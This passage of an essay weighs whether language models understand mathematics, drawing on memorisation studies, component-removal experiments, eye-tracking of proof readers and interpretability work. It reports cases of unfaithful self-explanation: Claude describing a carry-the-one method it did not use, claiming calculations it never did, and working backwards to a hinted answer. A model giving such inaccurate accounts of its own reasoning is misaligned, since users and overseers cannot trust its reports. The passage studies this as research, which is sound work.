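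For the smaller model, the 500 most influential texts contained the answer for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The texts that influenced mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions that asked the larger model to find the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential texts included a formula or program for slopes. A text that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others.

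The 5 million texts were only a sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare texts outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those texts had little influence.

These results are good evidence against recitation, at least for easy arithmetic. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because a student who imitates worked examples also learns a procedure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) counts applying a familiar procedure to a new problem as generalising, which seems fair. But someone can apply the slope formula to any two points without knowing why it works.

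### Removing memory from a model

If memory and reasoning used separate parts of a model, researchers could remove one and see what was left. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured how much the predictions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, depended on different components of its weights, averaged over a large sample of text. Components that matter for many texts score high, while those that matter for a memorised passage and little else score low. They then removed low-scoring components from three of the model's layers and tested it again.

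| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated them with precise machinery that little else uses. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than memorised passages.

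Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recitation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores on well-known mathematics benchmarks had risen after training that rewarded random or even wrong answers. Since such rewards teach no mathematics, the researchers suspected that the training had made the model retrieve memorised answers. They copied internal activity from the retrained model into the original, one layer at a time, and traced the retrieval mainly to layers 18 to 20. By turning certain neurons there up or down, they could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated problems. Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no sign of having memorised the problems, didn't have this pattern.

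This is close to what an examiner would want, which is a way to suppress recitation and see what the model can still do. But Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the retraining and right afterwards, and the model may have improved on some of these questions for other reasons.

### When the explanation doesn't match the method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described a different method of addition from the one it had used. They traced how the model calculated 36 + 59. One set of internal features produced an estimate of the sum, near 92. Another produced the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the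 tens.

The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but it had to develop its own way of adding. So its reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95 but misdescribes how the model got there. "Why is this step true?" is therefore a better question to ask a model in an oral examination than "How did you find it?"

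A model may describe a calculation it never did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no evidence of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

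Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off models' reasoning at various points and made them answer immediately. With no written reasoning at all, their largest model got about 20% of school word problems right on its first attempt in English, French and Chinese. Memory accounted for some of the early answers, but apparently not all. On competition problems, the models rarely had the answer early. The largest model had only 32 billion weights, so stronger ones may differ.

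### Watching people read proofs

People's descriptions of their own thinking can be wrong too. People leave out steps they aren't aware of and report steps that never happened. Researchers often ask people to think aloud while they work on a problem, but talking may distract them. It may also help them, because students who explain a text to themselves tend to learn more from it.

Eye-tracking avoids some of these problems. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) used cameras hidden under a screen to record the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they judged six purported proofs. The students spent 55% of their time on formulas, and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians moved between lines about 79 times per proof, and the students about 53 times.

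One argument depended on a false claim, that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. (The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3.) All the mathematicians rejected this argument, but only 55% of the students did. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the students did, especially where the second line needed a reason the text didn't give. But most lines needed one, so part of this difference may reflect how often the mathematicians moved between lines in general.

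These averages are a poor guide to any one reader. If the numbers of moves follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen mathematician would move between lines more often than a randomly chosen student only about 71% of the time. Eye movements also show where people look but not how they interpret what they read. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between reading to check a proof and reading to understand it.

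The eye-tracking study did show that mathematicians can be wrong about how they read. In earlier interviews, several had said they skim a proof for the big picture before checking the details. But the mathematicians in the study first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. One said afterwards that she would normally skim first, although her eye movements showed she hadn't. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no skimming of research papers either. Nobody would conclude that these mathematicians can't understand proofs, so Claude's false description of how it adds is not, by itself, good evidence that it doesn't understand addition.

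### Internal signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three kinds of understanding that researchers could look for inside a model. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal pattern connects the different ways a thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps those facts up to date. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them, as Nanda and colleagues' network did.

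Their example of keeping track of the world is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no board or rules. Yet the researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity, with error rates as low as 1.7%.

A network may contain information without using it. To test whether it uses the information, researchers can change the internal pattern and see whether the output changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. For the √2 proof, a researcher could look for a pattern that responds to "even", "twice a whole number" and "divisible by 2", then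 replace it with the pattern for "divisible by 3". If the model then wrote a = 3k instead of a = 2k, it would be using the concept in the proof.

Even then, the model might also have memorised the proof. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures to be common. Finding a stored proof therefore doesn't rule out understanding, and a general method found in the model may not have produced a particular answer.

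Researchers haven't agreed on an internal mark of understanding either. Some have proposed that a single direction in a model's internal activity separates reasoning from recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones. But a model that had memorised the answers to both might still represent the two kinds of question differently. The philosophical accounts disagree even about Nanda and colleagues' network. Beckmann and Queloz take its change of method as a sign of principled understanding. On Avigad's view, the network has very few of the abilities that make up understanding, since it can't justify, adapt or explain what it does.

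The methods are also hard to apply to a whole proof. Nanda and colleagues studied a single task and did much of the analysis by hand. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2025, making sense of a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. The √2 proof is several times longer, and a researcher would have to trace how the model chose each part of it.

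### Whether a strange method counts against understanding

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that evaluators look inside models to check whether they use the correct algorithm. This works well when the alternative is a shortcut that will fail on other problems, but there is often more than one correct algorithm. The rotation method would surprise most people who add on a clock, but it is mathematically sound and explains why the sums wrap round. Even Block, who used the example of intelligent Martians, didn't require a mind to work like ours.

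How much the method matters depends on what understanding is. If understanding is a set of abilities, a strange method counts against it only by giving us reason to expect failures that the test didn't reveal. If understanding is having the right plan or mental representation, the method matters even if it never fails. Someone who holds the second view still has to say which differences in method are important. It isn't enough to say that people don't do it that way, because people also differ from each other, as Hermite and Riemann did in how they thought about mathematics.

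Knowing that a model uses a strange method can at least help an examiner predict its mistakes. In a simplified version of Claude's method, the model estimates the sum and picks the nearest number with the right last digit. For 36 + 59, any estimate off by less than 5, such as 92, gives the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 88 gives 85. A student who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so the examiner couldn't tell from that answer alone which method produced it.
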